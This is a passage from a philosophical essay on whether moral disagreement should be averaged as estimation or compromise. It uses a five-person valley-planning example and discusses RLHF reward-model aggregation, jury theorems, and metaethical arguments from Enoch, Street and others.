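Once the organiser knows which differences last, they could test what changes them by giving everyone the rainfall records and a map of the waterline, then collecting new scores. If P4 learns that the house is above the waterline and raises the reservoir's score from 1 to 5, some of the earlier disagreement was due to a mistake, assuming the information is accurate and people take it in. The test doesn't separate judgments from interests, because the new 5 could be a corrected view of the plan or a corrected report of what the plan would do to P4. If the score stays at 1, P4 may have a real interest at stake or may simply distrust the map.

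Discussion can uncover mistakes that the organiser hadn't thought of. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite experiments in which some people revised a moral judgment after hearing a strong counterargument, or after noticing that it conflicted with a principle they accepted. But a panel's scores may also converge after a discussion because members defer to others or want to finish, so convergence alone doesn't show that arguments removed mistakes. Collecting scores privately before and after the discussion helps. A comparison group that scores twice without discussion is also important, because 14% of the ratings in the dilemma study changed sides with no intervention.

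The organiser can also vary the wording. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, reports six studies with 719 participants, in which the act people judged worse could change when the researchers asked for the same judgment in a different but equivalent way. If a panel answers a single form of the question ten times, any effect of the wording will recur each time and look like settled opinion.

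With a larger panel, the organiser could look for clusters. If the reservoir's low scores come mainly from households below the waterline, their interests are a natural explanation, though the same newspaper may also have misled these neighbours. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining people's preferences, describes a more formal version of this approach in Community Notes, where users rate how helpful notes about online content are. The model divides each rating into an overall level, the rater's general leniency, the note's quality, the ideological match between rater and note, and noise. A note succeeds only if its quality term is high enough, which in practice requires good ratings from people who usually disagree.

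This model treats disagreement between camps as slant and estimates quality from what remains. That is reasonable if good notes appeal equally to both camps. But if one camp in the valley is right about the rainfall and the other wrong, the model will count the correct opinion as slant.

### Fitting one score to many raters

Developers of language models often combine people's choices in a way that treats all disagreement as noise. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of responses. The developers use everyone's choices together to fit a *reward model*, which gives each response a single score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The usual formula for the fit is the Bradley–Terry model:

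P(a chosen over b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))).

Here u(a) is the score of response a, and the closer two scores are, the closer the choice between those responses is to a coin toss. The formula uses the same function u for all raters, so if P1 and P4 choose differently, it can only represent this as chance.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when raters really do have different preferences, the fitted scores rank the options by *Borda count*, which in their version is the average probability that a rater prefers the option to another one. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a model that can give any option any score, and no record of which rater made which choice.

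Apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite, the best fit makes the number of wins the formula predicts for each option equal to its actual number of wins. An option with more wins therefore needs a higher score.

The valley's three majorities of 3 to 2 give these totals:

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: reservoir** | – | 3 | 3 | **6** |
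| **B: small weir** | 2 | – | 3 | **5** |
| **C: no building** | 2 | 2 | – | **4** |

The best-fitting scores are about 0.27 for A, 0 for B and −0.27 for C. These scores would be accurate for a panel of nearly indifferent people, each with a 57% chance of choosing the reservoir over the weir. But P4 rates the weir five points above the reservoir and would presumably choose the weir every time.

The Borda order matches the order of the means only by coincidence. If P1, P2 and P3 had each given the reservoir a 7, instead of 9, 9 and 8, they would still have chosen it over both other plans, so the wins would still be 6, 5 and 4. But the reservoir's mean would fall from 6.2 to 5.2, and the weir would have the highest mean. Since the two cases produce identical comparisons, no method that uses only anonymous comparisons can find the plan with the highest mean in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues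 prove a general version of this result.

They also show that, under a mild technical condition, the fit does rank the options by mean score if people's departures from the mean are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. Departures caused by ordinary slips may come close to this, but those caused by interests generally don't. P4's scores are 5.2 points below the mean for the reservoir, equal to it for the weir and 4 points above it for no building, and a single house could explain all three differences.

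The paper's example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The fitted model therefore gives that information a low score, even though its average benefit is high because it matters so much to the students who need it. But Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

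Real systems may not follow the Borda count exactly. Stanford notes that developers may collect more comparisons of long or controversial responses, and that different groups of raters may see different pairs of responses. Either would change how the fitted model combines people's preferences, and the result might not match any recognised voting rule.

### Alternatives to a single score

One alternative is to estimate a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which raters had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. In one version of their method, differences between the responses explained 89% of the variance in scores for the helpfulness half and 77% for the harmlessness half. When the researchers merged the halves without labelling them, the figure fell to 53%.

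The method therefore detected that the data mixed two standards. But it can't identify the source of a wide range, because one rater who wavers and two raters who firmly disagree can both produce one. Telling these cases apart requires repeated answers from identifiable people.

Another approach is to keep each rater's labels separate. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) cites evidence that preserving disagreement can improve a model's performance and bring out minority views. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) proposed that developers explicitly choose whose labels a model follows, much as they might choose the members of a jury. This makes the weights visible, but developers still have to justify them, by the jurors' reliability if the aim is estimation or by their standing if the aim is compromise.

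*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures how much is lost by treating many users as one. It notes that methods such as RLHF were originally designed around a single user, perhaps a representative one, whose choices are noisy. It defines *distortion* as the highest average utility a system could achieve divided by the average utility it does achieve. In the altered valley example, the fit selects the reservoir, with an average utility of 5.2, when the weir would have given 6.0, so the distortion is 6.0/5.2, or about 1.15.

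The paper assumes that each user's choices are partly random, and obtains much less pessimistic limits on distortion than it could if everyone always chose the option they preferred. This is because noise in a person's choices can reveal how strongly they feel. In the kidney study, people wavered most when they saw little difference between the patients. Similarly, if P1 chooses the reservoir over the weir eight times out of ten, while P4 chooses the weir every time, this is some evidence that P4 cares more. The inference assumes that the same difference in value makes everyone waver equally. Without that assumption, P4 might just be a more decisive person with a mild preference, and we would still need a way to put different people's scores on a common scale.

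## What follows if moral realism is true

Suppose each plan for the valley has a true value that doesn't depend on what the five people on the panel think. It doesn't follow that we should treat their scores as estimates of that value, as the simple thesis claims. The scores might not reflect it, just as a room has a temperature even if its only thermometer is broken. Enoch, himself a realist, points out in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* (2008) that realism is a claim about what moral truths there are, and leaves open whether anyone's opinions reflect them. We need further premises to conclude that averaging the scores can bring us closer to the truth.

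### What estimation needs

For the mean of a panel's scores to be a good estimate of true value, roughly five conditions have to hold:

- There is a single correct value function for the options.
- The scores are about that function.
- The scorers are at least somewhat reliable, so that better options tend to get higher scores.
- Their errors differ, so that some of them cancel.
- Their scores share a scale, and the correct function has distances on that scale as well as an order.

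Statistical models of voting, such as those in Pivato's *Voting rules as statistical estimators* (2011), combine an unknown true state of the world with an error model for the voters' reports. A metaethical theory could at most provide the true state. The error model describes the voters, so we have to get it some other way.

Realism doesn't even imply that every moral question has a single correct value function. Enoch defines realism as the view that there are some objective moral truths. Under that definition, other values can be local to a culture, and some moral questions can have no determinate answer. A realist about the wrongness of torture could consistently think that nothing settles whether a small weir is better than an untouched valley.

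Even when everyone judges sincerely, the scores can also fail to be about the correct function, because panelists may mean different things by the same words. Enoch discusses two communities that apply "wrong" to such different acts that we might doubt whether they mean the same thing by it. He treats this as part of a general problem for realists, who have to explain how moral words get their meaning. If P1 takes "good for the valley" to mean income and P4 takes it to mean the health of the river, both can be right, but their average doesn't estimate either quantity.

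There might be a true ranking of the plans but no fact about how much better one plan is than another. The panel's rankings could then still be evidence of the true ranking, but a mean score of 6.2 would not be an estimate of any true value.

### Street's evolutionary challenge

The most serious doubts are about reliability and shared error. Street argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) that if realism is true, most of our value judgments are probably wrong. She uses "realism" to mean the view that some truths about value don't depend on our attitudes, even those we would have after careful reflection.

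Street starts from the premise that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Nearly everyone thinks that the survival of their family matters, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return a favour. Creatures with the opposite tendencies would have left few descendants. The influence is indirect, since selection acted on simple motives that we partly share with chimpanzees, and these motives then shaped our considered judgments. If we had evolved more like lions, she suggests, we might have had a very different attitude to males who kill the offspring of other males. She admits that the details are speculative, and her conclusion holds only if the outline is right.

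A realist then has to say how these pressures relate to the independent truths. If there is no relation, forming values under the influence of selection is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat: we would arrive only by luck. Street argues that reflection would not fix this, because we can only test a value judgment against the ordinary facts and other value judgments, which selection has distorted too.

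If there is a relation, the natural proposal is that selection tracked the truth, because ancestors who could recognise good reasons survived more often. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a rival she calls the adaptive link account. On that account, the judgment "we should help those who have helped us" spread because it led our ancestors to respond to help in a useful way, much as a reflex pulls a hand from a hot surface. This account is simpler because it doesn't require independent truths about value. Street also finds it clearer and thinks it better explains why we make these judgments rather than others.

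If Street is right, averaging can't remove the distortion, because everyone on the panel inherited it from common ancestors. For example, the reservoir might dry up a river used by strangers far downstream, whose welfare in fact matters as much as anyone's. If all five people care more about their neighbours, and this makes each of their scores for the reservoir two points too high, the mean should be 4.2 instead of 6.2, and the weir is the better plan. Because the error is wholly shared, it would be just as large in a panel of five thousand.

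Some realists reply that natural selection favoured an ability to track moral truths. Street quotes Derek Parfit's suggestion that selection may have favoured our ability to respond to reasons as it favoured the cheetah's speed, and Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to a tracking relation all fail. But even if tracking occurred, selection would have favoured accuracy only where it helped people to reproduce. It is hard to see how this would have made our ancestors accurate about what they owed to distant strangers.

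Other realists, including Enoch in later work, accept that selection didn't track moral truth but deny that our being right would therefore be a coincidence. Suppose that survival is good. Selection made us value survival because creatures that value it leave more descendants, so we ended up valuing something good without detecting its goodness. An obvious objection is that selection would have led us to believe survival is good whether or not it was. The realist can answer that we also have to use our eyes to check our eyesight, and that no source of belief could pass a test that forbade us to rely on it. This seems a fair reply to a general sceptic, but it is less reassuring about a panel, because it supports only judgments that stay close to the assumed truth.

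The challenge also applies more to the basic values behind a score than to the factual beliefs behind it. P1 and P4 may disagree mainly about rainfall, and evolution is unlikely to have given the whole panel the same bias about rainfall. Averaging could then reduce the factual errors in their scores and leave any error in their basic values unchanged.

### What disagreement shows

Disagreement is evidence about reliability too. Sinhababu's *The reliable route from nonmoral evidence to moral conclusions* defines the reliability of a way of forming beliefs as the share of the beliefs it produces that are true. We can't measure this for moral beliefs by assuming which of them are true, but if a process produces contradictory beliefs, that counts against its reliability whichever belief is correct. Three people on the valley panel put the reservoir first and two the untouched valley, so at most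 three of the five are right about which plan is best. If the weir is best, none of them is right.

The scores set a similar lower limit on error. The five scores for the reservoir have a standard deviation of about 3.2 around their mean, and their typical distance from any other number, measured the same way, is greater. So if all five are judgments of one true value, their typical error is at least about 3.2 points on a ten-point scale, whatever that value is. The five scores for the weir are identical, so their lower limit is zero, and everyone could be right or could be making the same mistake.

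Many people draw a stronger conclusion from disagreement, that there is no moral truth to find. Enoch examines the arguments for this and finds them weak. The ancient Greeks accepted slavery and we reject it, but this shows only that no view of slavery has been universally accepted. A more careful argument is that the best explanation of widespread moral disagreement is that people's opinions reflect their ways of life and not an independent moral reality. Enoch answers that realists can explain the disagreement in plenty of other ways. For example, moral questions are complicated, people reason badly, and many find it hard to imagine being in someone else's position.

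Enoch gives most weight to self-interest in explaining moral disagreement. Peter Singer and Peter Unger believe that morality requires us to give almost all our money to famine relief. Even if they are right, it is easy to see why hardly anyone agrees, because agreeing would mean either giving up most of what we own or admitting that we are terrible people. People who disagree about a mathematical conjecture usually have much less at stake. Enoch adds that we would be surprised to find the rich believing in socialism and the poor in libertarianism.

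The argument from disagreement is harder to answer when the people who disagree seem equally careful and well informed. Enoch compares this to a case in which Joan and John carefully do the same long calculation and get different results. We conclude that one of them made a mistake, even if we can't find it, rather than that arithmetic has no right answers, because we already believe that the calculation has one answer. A moral realist can reason in the same way about two thoughtful people who disagree over drug laws. This won't persuade someone who is undecided about realism, and Enoch grants that apparently faultless disagreement gives such a person some reason to doubt it. He also grants that widespread agreement could have supported realism, so the lack of agreement makes realism somewhat less plausible.

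This defence of realism weakens the case for averaging, however, because if self-interest distorts moral judgment, people with the same interests will tend to make errors in the same direction. Suppose that P1, P2 and P3 own land that the reservoir would irrigate and so sincerely score it two points too high, while P4 and P5 stand to lose from it and score it two points too low. Without the bias, the scores would have been 7, 7, 6, 3 and 6, with a mean of 5.8, so the weir would have won. The errors only partly cancel because more of the panel would gain from the reservoir than lose. An organiser who accepts Enoch's explanation should look for judges with nothing at stake, or at least balance the interests on the panel.

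### When the truth is a sum of interests

So far, the true value has been something the panel could get right or wrong. On some realist theories, it consists of facts about the people themselves. Classical utilitarians hold that an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains, and a realist can add that this is true whatever anyone thinks. Suppose that such a theory is correct, that the plans affect only the five people in the table, and that their scores accurately report their interests in a common unit. The totals of 31, 30 and 25 are then the true values of the plans rather than evidence of them, and the reservoir is the best plan.

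This case is a counterexample to the simple thesis. Realism is true, yet the scores that belong in the sum are reports of interests. P1's 9 and P4's 1 are both correct, so the sum doesn't rely on errors cancelling out. P4's loss is included because it is one of the things that make the reservoir good or bad, not because influence should be shared fairly.

The arithmetic can hide the difference. In an estimate, each score is the true value plus an error. Here the true value, expressed as an average, is

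v\*(x) = (1/n) Σ uᵢ(x),

where uᵢ(x) is what option x does for person i. Each person's interest is then v\*(x) plus a deviation, which looks like an error. For the reservoir the deviations are 2.8, 2.8, 1.8, −5.2 and −2.2. They add up to zero by definition, in a group of any size and whether or not people's interests are independent, but only if nobody is missing. Leaving out an outlier might improve an estimate. Leaving out P4 here raises the reservoir's mean to 7.5, which is wrong by 1.3. If the organiser can only ask a few of the valley's residents, the deviations do become a source of error, and a random sample is the usual remedy.

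On this theory, every fully informed judge would score the reservoir at 6.2. P4 could correctly report an interest of 1 and a judgment of 6.2. An organiser can therefore collect interests and add them up, or collect judgments and treat each one as an estimate of the result.

Whether a simple sum is the correct formula is a moral question. Prioritarians think that a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is. One way to represent this is to add the square roots of people's welfare, assuming that zero on the scale has a real meaning. The reservoir then gets about 11.8, the weir 12.2 and the untouched valley 10.7, so the weir ranks first. A realist who adds up interests therefore relies on a judgment about how to add them, and Street's challenge applies to that judgment too.

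### Measuring the sum with noise

People don't report their own interests perfectly, so in practice the sum involves some estimation too. Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, works out how well a planner can do with imprecise reports. Each person i has a welfare function uᵢ and a calibration constant cᵢ, which converts that person's units into common ones. The planner wants the option with the highest average of cᵢuᵢ(x), but doesn't know the constants and sees only

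vᵢ(x) = uᵢ(x) + εᵢ(x),

where εᵢ is the error in person i's report. The planner simply picks the option with the highest average of vᵢ(x).

Each report is a noisy measurement of the welfare of the person who gave it, so P4's report and P1's have different targets. Averaging the reports adds the interests together, as the theory of value requires, and also reduces the effect of the noise.

Pivato assumes that the errors are independent from person to person and average zero, that the calibration constants are independent with an average of 1, and that both have limited variances, σ²ₑ for the errors and σ²꜀ for the constants. If M is a bound on the typical size of people's welfare scores, the planner's choice will fall short of the best option by no more than δ, with a probability of at least 1 − p, once the population reaches

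8(M²σ²꜀ + σ²ₑ) / (pδ²).

In Pivato's example, M is 5, σ²꜀ is 1 and σ²ₑ is 5. A population of 8 × 30 / (0.01 × 0.04), or 600,000 people, is enough for the planner to be 99% sure of coming within 0.2 points of the best average. A smaller population may be enough in practice, since the formula gives an upper bound on the number needed. For a panel of five, with the same variances and a 95% standard, the formula guarantees only that the chosen plan is within 31 points of the best, which is uninformative because the scale is only ten points long.

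Averaging over a large population doesn't remove biases that many people share. The theorem assumes that errors average zero, but Pivato cites evidence that people systematically mispredict their own happiness. If most people overestimate how unhappy they would be after moving house, even a survey of a whole country would undervalue plans that require people to move. The planner also shouldn't reduce P4's weight because P4 predicts their own welfare badly. That would count P4's interests for less, and the planner needs to measure those interests better instead.

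Pivato's *Condorcet Meets Bentham* (2014) gives a condition under which a planner who has only votes can find the option with the most total welfare by majority voting. A majority prefers one option to another if the median person's gain in welfare from it is positive, and that option has more total welfare if the mean gain is positive. If the median and mean gains have the same sign for every pair of options, the option that beats each of the others by majority also has the highest total welfare.

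The valley scores, read as interests, meet this condition. The differences between the reservoir and the weir are 3, 3, 2, −5 and −2, so the median is 2 and the mean is 0.2. The median and mean are also positive for the other two pairs. The altered scores used earlier, in which P1, P2 and P3 each give the reservoir a 7, fail the condition because the median difference is still positive but the mean is negative.

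Pivato proves that the condition very probably holds in a large population if each person's welfare function is drawn independently from the same suitable distribution, such as a bell-shaped one whose mean differs between options. In one example with seven options and 10,000 voters, the probability is at least 97.5%. The assumption is less plausible when a small group would lose a lot and everyone else would gain a little, as often happens with reservoirs.

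Pivato contrasts this result with Condorcet's jury theorem, which is about finding the correct answer to a factual question rather than maximising welfare. For a realist who thinks the best option is the one with the most welfare, the contrast disappears, because which option has the most welfare is a factual question.

### Compromising with people who are mistaken

A realist who is confident about the true value still has to decide how to treat people who reject it. Enoch has argued elsewhere that conflicts of mere preference call for impartiality in a way that factual disputes do not, so realists might have less reason to compromise. But he also warns against confusing reasons for action with reasons for belief. The fact that we ought to be tolerant isn't evidence against realism. By the same reasoning, the truth of realism doesn't settle whether we may impose the correct answer on people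 who reject it.

John Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993) gives the best-known account of why this matters. Rawls thought that reasonable people in a free society will go on holding incompatible religious, philosophical and moral views, because the evidence is complex, people weigh it differently, and their experiences of life differ. He called this reasonable pluralism. One of these views could still be true, and Enoch notes that Rawls had denied in 1980 that such disagreement implies scepticism or relativism about morality. But Rawls thought that when citizens use political power over one another in constitutional matters, they should rely on principles that the others could reasonably accept. A realist might therefore have a moral reason not to enforce everything she believes.

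This isn't an argument for averaging. Rawls hoped that people could each endorse the same political principles from within their own views, which he distinguished from striking a balance between existing views. It is also unclear whether his restriction covers ordinary decisions such as whether to build a weir.

Simon Căbulea May's *Principled Compromise and the Abortion Controversy* (2005) is more sceptical. May argues that the only reasons for moral compromise in politics are pragmatic. Suppose P2 is certain that P2's scores are the true values of the three plans: 9 for the reservoir, 6 for the weir and 3 for building nothing. If P2 insists on the reservoir, P4 may be able to block it, and then nobody will build anything. Insisting has an expected value of 9q + 3(1 − q), where q is the chance of success, and this is less than 6 whenever q is below one half. P2 should then accept the weir,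 simply because it is the best result P2 can expect. This pragmatic reason need not be selfish, since P2 may care only about the good of the valley.

P2 might also move towards the weir because P4 has cast doubt on the rainfall figures. In that case P2 is correcting a judgment rather than compromising on it. May denies that the disagreement gives P2 a further reason of principle that would apply even if P2 could get the reservoir built without sacrificing anything and had no new doubts. If P4 is mistaken about the reservoir, P4's sincere belief doesn't make the weir a better plan.

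Daniel Weinstock, in *On the Possibility of Principled Moral Compromise* (2013), replies that there are principled reasons too. One is that although a fair procedure might entitle the winners to impose their view, real democratic procedures are not fully fair, and winners can partly make up for this by making concessions. If P2 got the reservoir approved only because P4 couldn't afford to attend the hearings, P2 would seem to owe P4 something, even if P4 is wrong about the reservoir. Weinstock also appeals to the respect that members of a community owe one another.

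A defender of May could answer that P2 isn't compromising in this case either. If it would be wrong to impose the reservoir after an unfair hearing, then P2's full moral view recommends some concession, and P2 gives up nothing by making one. This looks partly like a dispute about the word "compromise". P2 can believe both that the reservoir is the best plan and that it would be wrong to force it on P4, and a realist can regard both beliefs as true.

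If P2 accepts Weinstock's reasons and proposes averaging the panel's judgments as a compromise, the reservoir still wins under equal weights, by 6.2 to 6.0, even though it is P4's last choice. A realist who thinks P4 is owed a concession may therefore need to do more than include P4's judgments in the average.

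## What follows if moral realism is false

Suppose the plans for the valley have no value independent of what anyone thinks or wants. According to the simple thesis, the panel then has nothing to estimate, so its members should compromise. This combines the claim that the scores have no correct answer in common with the claim that people who merely want different things owe each other a fair share of influence. Both claims depend on what takes the place of an independent truth, and anti-realists disagree about that.

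### Which mistakes remain

If error theorists such as J. L. Mackie are right, P1 and P4 are both mistaken, P1 in thinking the reservoir would be morally very good and P4 in thinking it would be morally very bad. Since no score is correct, averaging can't cancel out their mistakes to reach a correct one. It would still reduce noise, just as averaging the opinions of fifty astrologers would give a steadier figure for how strongly Mars affects people's tempers. But that figure would only estimate what astrologers tend to believe, and the panel's average of 6.2 would only estimate what people like its members tend to believe about the reservoir. An error theorist can accept that people have wants and interests, and can average reports of them, but can't call the option with the highest average morally best.

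Simple subjectivists treat a moral judgment as a report of the speaker's own attitude. When P4 calls the reservoir bad, P4 means roughly "I'm against it", so P1 and P4 can both be telling the truth. On this view P4 can misread the scale or misjudge how strong a feeling is, but can hardly be wrong about value itself. P4 can still be wrong about means. If P4 opposes the reservoir only to keep the house dry, and the house is above the waterline, the low score doesn't serve that aim.

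Other subjectivists think that what is good depends on what people would want if they knew the relevant facts and had thought about them carefully. On this view, people can be badly wrong about value because they can mispredict their own informed preferences. If reflection would lead all five people on the panel to the same scores, the panel has a single correct value function, and averaging can estimate it. This would be estimation without moral realism, because the function depends on human attitudes. If the five would still disagree after reflection, each has a different correct value function.

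A simple model covers the cases in between. Let uᵢ be the score that person i would give a plan under ideal conditions, and suppose that these ideal scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance τ². Each actual score vᵢ is uᵢ plus an independent, bell-shaped error with variance σ². If we know μ, the best estimate of person i's ideal score is

μ + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (vᵢ − μ).

If τ² is zero, everyone has the same ideal score, and P4's report adds no information beyond μ. If σ² is zero, P4's report is exactly right, so we can ignore everyone else's. If the two variances are equal and we use the panel's mean of 6.2 for μ, we estimate P4's ideal score for the reservoir as 6.2 − 5.2/2, or 3.6. Other people's scores are therefore evidence of what P4 would want on reflection, to the extent that people's reflective values are alike. As with the settled scores earlier, we can't learn the ratio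 of the variances by asking the panel again.

Relativists hold that moral truth depends on the standards of a society or other group. Members can misapply the standards they share, so they have a common target. Suppose that P1, P2 and P3 come from a farming town whose moral code puts livelihoods first, while P4 and P5 come from a fishing village whose code puts the river first. The reservoir's mean is about 8.7 among the townspeople and 2.5 among the villagers. Each figure may be a reasonable estimate of how good the plan is by that community's code, but the overall mean of 6.2 doesn't estimate how good it is by either code.

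Expressivists follow Ayer in thinking that moral judgments express attitudes. Simon Blackburn, a leading expressivist, argues that expressivists can still talk about moral truth and error much as other people do, which would let them call a score mistaken. Sinclair (2014), in *On Standing One's Ground*, quotes Blackburn's view that our responses explain why we call cruelty wrong, but not why it is wrong. On this view, cruelty is wrong because of what it involves, and it would be wrong even if it didn't offend us.

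An expressivist who says "I may be wrong about the reservoir" allows that a better-informed or more sympathetic person might feel differently, and that their attitude would be better than hers. She can also think that the average of five careful people's judgments is more likely to be right than her own. In doing so, she relies on her own approval of careful and sympathetic judges. Someone who admired other qualities would choose a different panel, and they could settle the matter only by moral argument.

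### When each voter has her own correct answer

According to Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems*, the main metaphysical assumption of results like Condorcet's theorem is that an objectively correct alternative exists. But a version of that theorem can hold without a single correct answer for everyone if each voter has a correct answer of her own.

List and Spiekermann (2016), in *The Condorcet jury theorem and voter-specific truth*, develop this version from an idea of the philosopher Alvin Goldman. According to *What Should the Voter Know*, Goldman assumed that citizens vote for the candidate they expect to do most for their own ends, which may be selfish or altruistic. Voters can be wrong about which candidate that is, so there is a correct answer for each voter. The electorate has a correct outcome only in the sense that one follows from these individual answers, and a different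 electorate would have a different one.

The political scientist Nicholas Miller had generalised the jury theorem to conflicting interests in 1986. Miller (1994), in *Individual Errors and Collective Performance*, restates the result. He defines a voter's true interest as the preference she would have if she were completely informed, and her competence p as the probability that she votes for the option that serves it. Suppose that there are two options and that M is the share of voters whose true interests favour the more widely favoured one. If everyone is equally competent, that option can expect a share of the vote equal to

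M\* = pM + (1 − p)(1 − M).

Some natural supporters of the option vote against it by mistake, and some natural opponents vote for it. Since it has more natural supporters than opponents, it loses more votes than it gains from these mistakes, but it keeps an expected majority as long as p is above one half.

If 60% of a valley's 1,000 voters would prefer the reservoir to the weir when fully informed, and each voter has a competence of 0.7 (a 70% chance of voting for the option they would prefer if informed), the reservoir's expected share of the vote is 54%. Of this, 42 points come from voters who would prefer the reservoir and 12 from voters who would prefer the weir but vote mistakenly. If the voters err independently, the reservoir wins a majority with a probability of more than 99%. On a panel of five that divides 3 to 2, the probability is only about 58%, lower than the competence of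 a single voter, so the group outperforms its average member only above a certain size.

The result also depends on who makes the mistakes. If the majority group has average competence p₁ and the minority group p₂, both above one half, the majority's interests tend to prevail in a large electorate when

M / (1 − M) > (p₂ − ½) / (p₁ − ½).

Suppose people who stand to lose from the reservoir study the plans more closely, so that p₂ is 0.7 and p₁ is 0.6. The left side is then 1.5 and the right side is 2. The reservoir's expected share of the vote is now 0.36 + 0.12, or 48%, so a large electorate would probably reject the plan that most of its members would want if they were fully informed.

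Miller used American election surveys from 1984 and 1988 to look for such effects. For each political issue, he compared a simulated referendum with a simulated election in which people voted for the candidate whose position they thought was closer to their own. The two results differed little, even though many respondents were wrong about the candidates. This supports the claim that mistakes about candidates tend to cancel out. It doesn't test whether people know their own interests, because he treated their stated opinions as correct.

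Majority voting tracks what suits more people, but not how much it matters to each of them. If people's scores report their informed interests with some error, their average also reflects how much the outcome matters to each person, as in Pivato's model of a planner who adds up imprecise reports. Both methods can therefore estimate facts about the residents even if moral realism is false, but we still need a reason why P4, for whom the reservoir is the wrong answer, should accept the result.

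### Enoch's argument from impartiality

Enoch thinks that if anti-realists were right, we would have to compromise far more than we should, and he uses this as an argument against them. He first presented the argument in *How Objectivity Matters* (2010) and returned to it in a book, *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). In outline, it goes as follows:

1. When people have to act together and differ only in their preferences, they should settle the matter impartially, and it is wrong for any of them to insist on their own way.
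2. If morality were a matter of preference, moral conflicts would be conflicts of this kind.
3. It would then be wrong to insist on one's own way in a moral conflict.
4. But in some moral conflicts, it is permissible to insist.
5. Therefore, morality is not a matter of preference.

Enoch illustrates the first step with two friends who want to spend the afternoon together, but one wants to see a film and the other wants to play tennis. They should toss a coin or take turns, because anyone who insists is treating their own preference as more important just because it is theirs.

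For the fourth step, he imagines two people who have to agree on a course of action when one option would cause dogs serious pain. Björnsson and Francén Olinder give a version in *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism* in which two researchers are choosing between experimental methods, and the painful one is slightly cheaper. The researcher who objects to the suffering doesn't have to settle the matter by tossing a coin. The conflict resembles a factual dispute in this respect. If you correctly think that cutting the red wire will defuse a bomb, and I think it's the blue one, you shouldn't agree to take turns.

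Enoch accepts that the impartiality principle has exceptions, perhaps many. He also sets aside cases where the disagreement itself should make people less confident, and cases where insisting would have seriously bad consequences. Anti-realists might reply that moral preferences are special and that people may insist on them, but Enoch considers this ad hoc unless they can explain why.

People who hold the simple thesis accept the first two steps. They treat the third as advice for anti-realists, whereas Enoch treats it as a reason to reject anti-realism. Objections to the first two steps therefore also weaken the inference from anti-realism to compromise.

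### Do conflicts of preference call for compromise?

Manne and Sobel, in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, doubt the first step. If you own two watches and I want both, you don't owe me one of them. If I want Syracuse to beat Cornell at lacrosse and you want the opposite, neither of us has to become neutral. The friends in Enoch's example are unusual because both would rather do either activity together than spend the afternoon apart. That gives them a reason to settle on something, which may be why compromise is appropriate.

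Manne and Sobel test this by giving people in a moral conflict the same need to coordinate. Two people can rescue a child only by acting together, and each thinks the other's method is slightly worse morally. If they have tried to persuade each other and failed, they should surely toss a coin. In another case, one friend wants to spend the afternoon torturing a dog and the other wants to play tennis. Even if they have no moral disagreement, because the first friend agrees that torture is wrong and simply wants to do it, the second shouldn't compromise. Manne and Sobel conclude that whether people may refuse to compromise depends on how important it is that they get their way, not on whether the conflict is moral.

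One person's claim can matter more than another's even when their preferences are equally strong. A couple who share vegetarian dinners disagree about adding shrimp. He finds it delicious, she finds it disgusting, and they feel equally strongly. Manne and Sobel think she may refuse, because having a veto over what we eat matters more than eating whatever we like. Their intuition is no stronger when her objection is moral. If the couple scored the two menus, the average scores could be equal even though her claim was stronger.

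It isn't clear that every anti-realist can use this reply. A simple subjectivist may only be able to say that something is important to a particular person, and torturing the dog might be very important to the torturer. Manne and Sobel leave this open, and say that their cases count against Enoch only if other people share their intuitions.

Sepielli, in a review of *Taking Morality Seriously*, keeps the impartiality principle but argues that Enoch leaves out the dog, whose interests are much stronger than those of the two people. On Sepielli's view, an impartial solution already favours whoever defends the dog. Enoch has objected, in response to a similar suggestion, that an impartial count would give some weight to the wish to torture a dog, when that wish should count for nothing. Sepielli answers that impartiality requires that everyone matter, but not that every taste does. In the valley,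 someone who opposed the reservoir for the sake of people downstream might look stubborn only because the table leaves those people out.

Björnsson and Francén Olinder argue that to judge an action right is already to think that it takes proper account of everyone's interests and preferences. A person who stands by such a judgment isn't favouring a preference merely because it is hers. If she also compromised with her opponent, she would in effect count the opponent's preferences twice. Björnsson and Francén Olinder think noncognitivists and relativists can accept this explanation. Moral attitudes may function to help people cooperate when their preferences clash, and these attitudes couldn't do this well if people treated them as just more preferences to trade.

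A subjectivist can also argue that it isn't partial to insist on a desire that doesn't favour oneself or one's friends. For example, P5 might oppose the reservoir because someone would lose a home, and would feel the same whoever it was. But P1 might support the reservoir out of an equally impartial concern for farm workers. Both could then insist on their desires without being partial, and we would still need some other way to decide between them.

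Sinclair defends expressivism against the second step by describing attitudes that are more than preferences. A person with a *serious negotiating concern* endorses it on reflection, resists giving it up, considers it very important, and hopes and tries to get others to share it. Some environmentalists have such a concern for wilderness. Sinclair imagines two nations that both claim a small river island because it is central to their national identity. Even if no independent truth settles who should have it, neither nation has to accept a coin toss, and holding out may give them time to find a better solution. Expressivists describe moral attitudes in much the same way, so they can explain why people may stand by them.

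This doesn't require people to think their own concerns matter more than anyone else's, because each side can grant the other the same permission. But Sinclair accepts that both sides in the animal experiment may then be entitled to stand their ground, whereas many people who share Enoch's intuition probably think only one side is.

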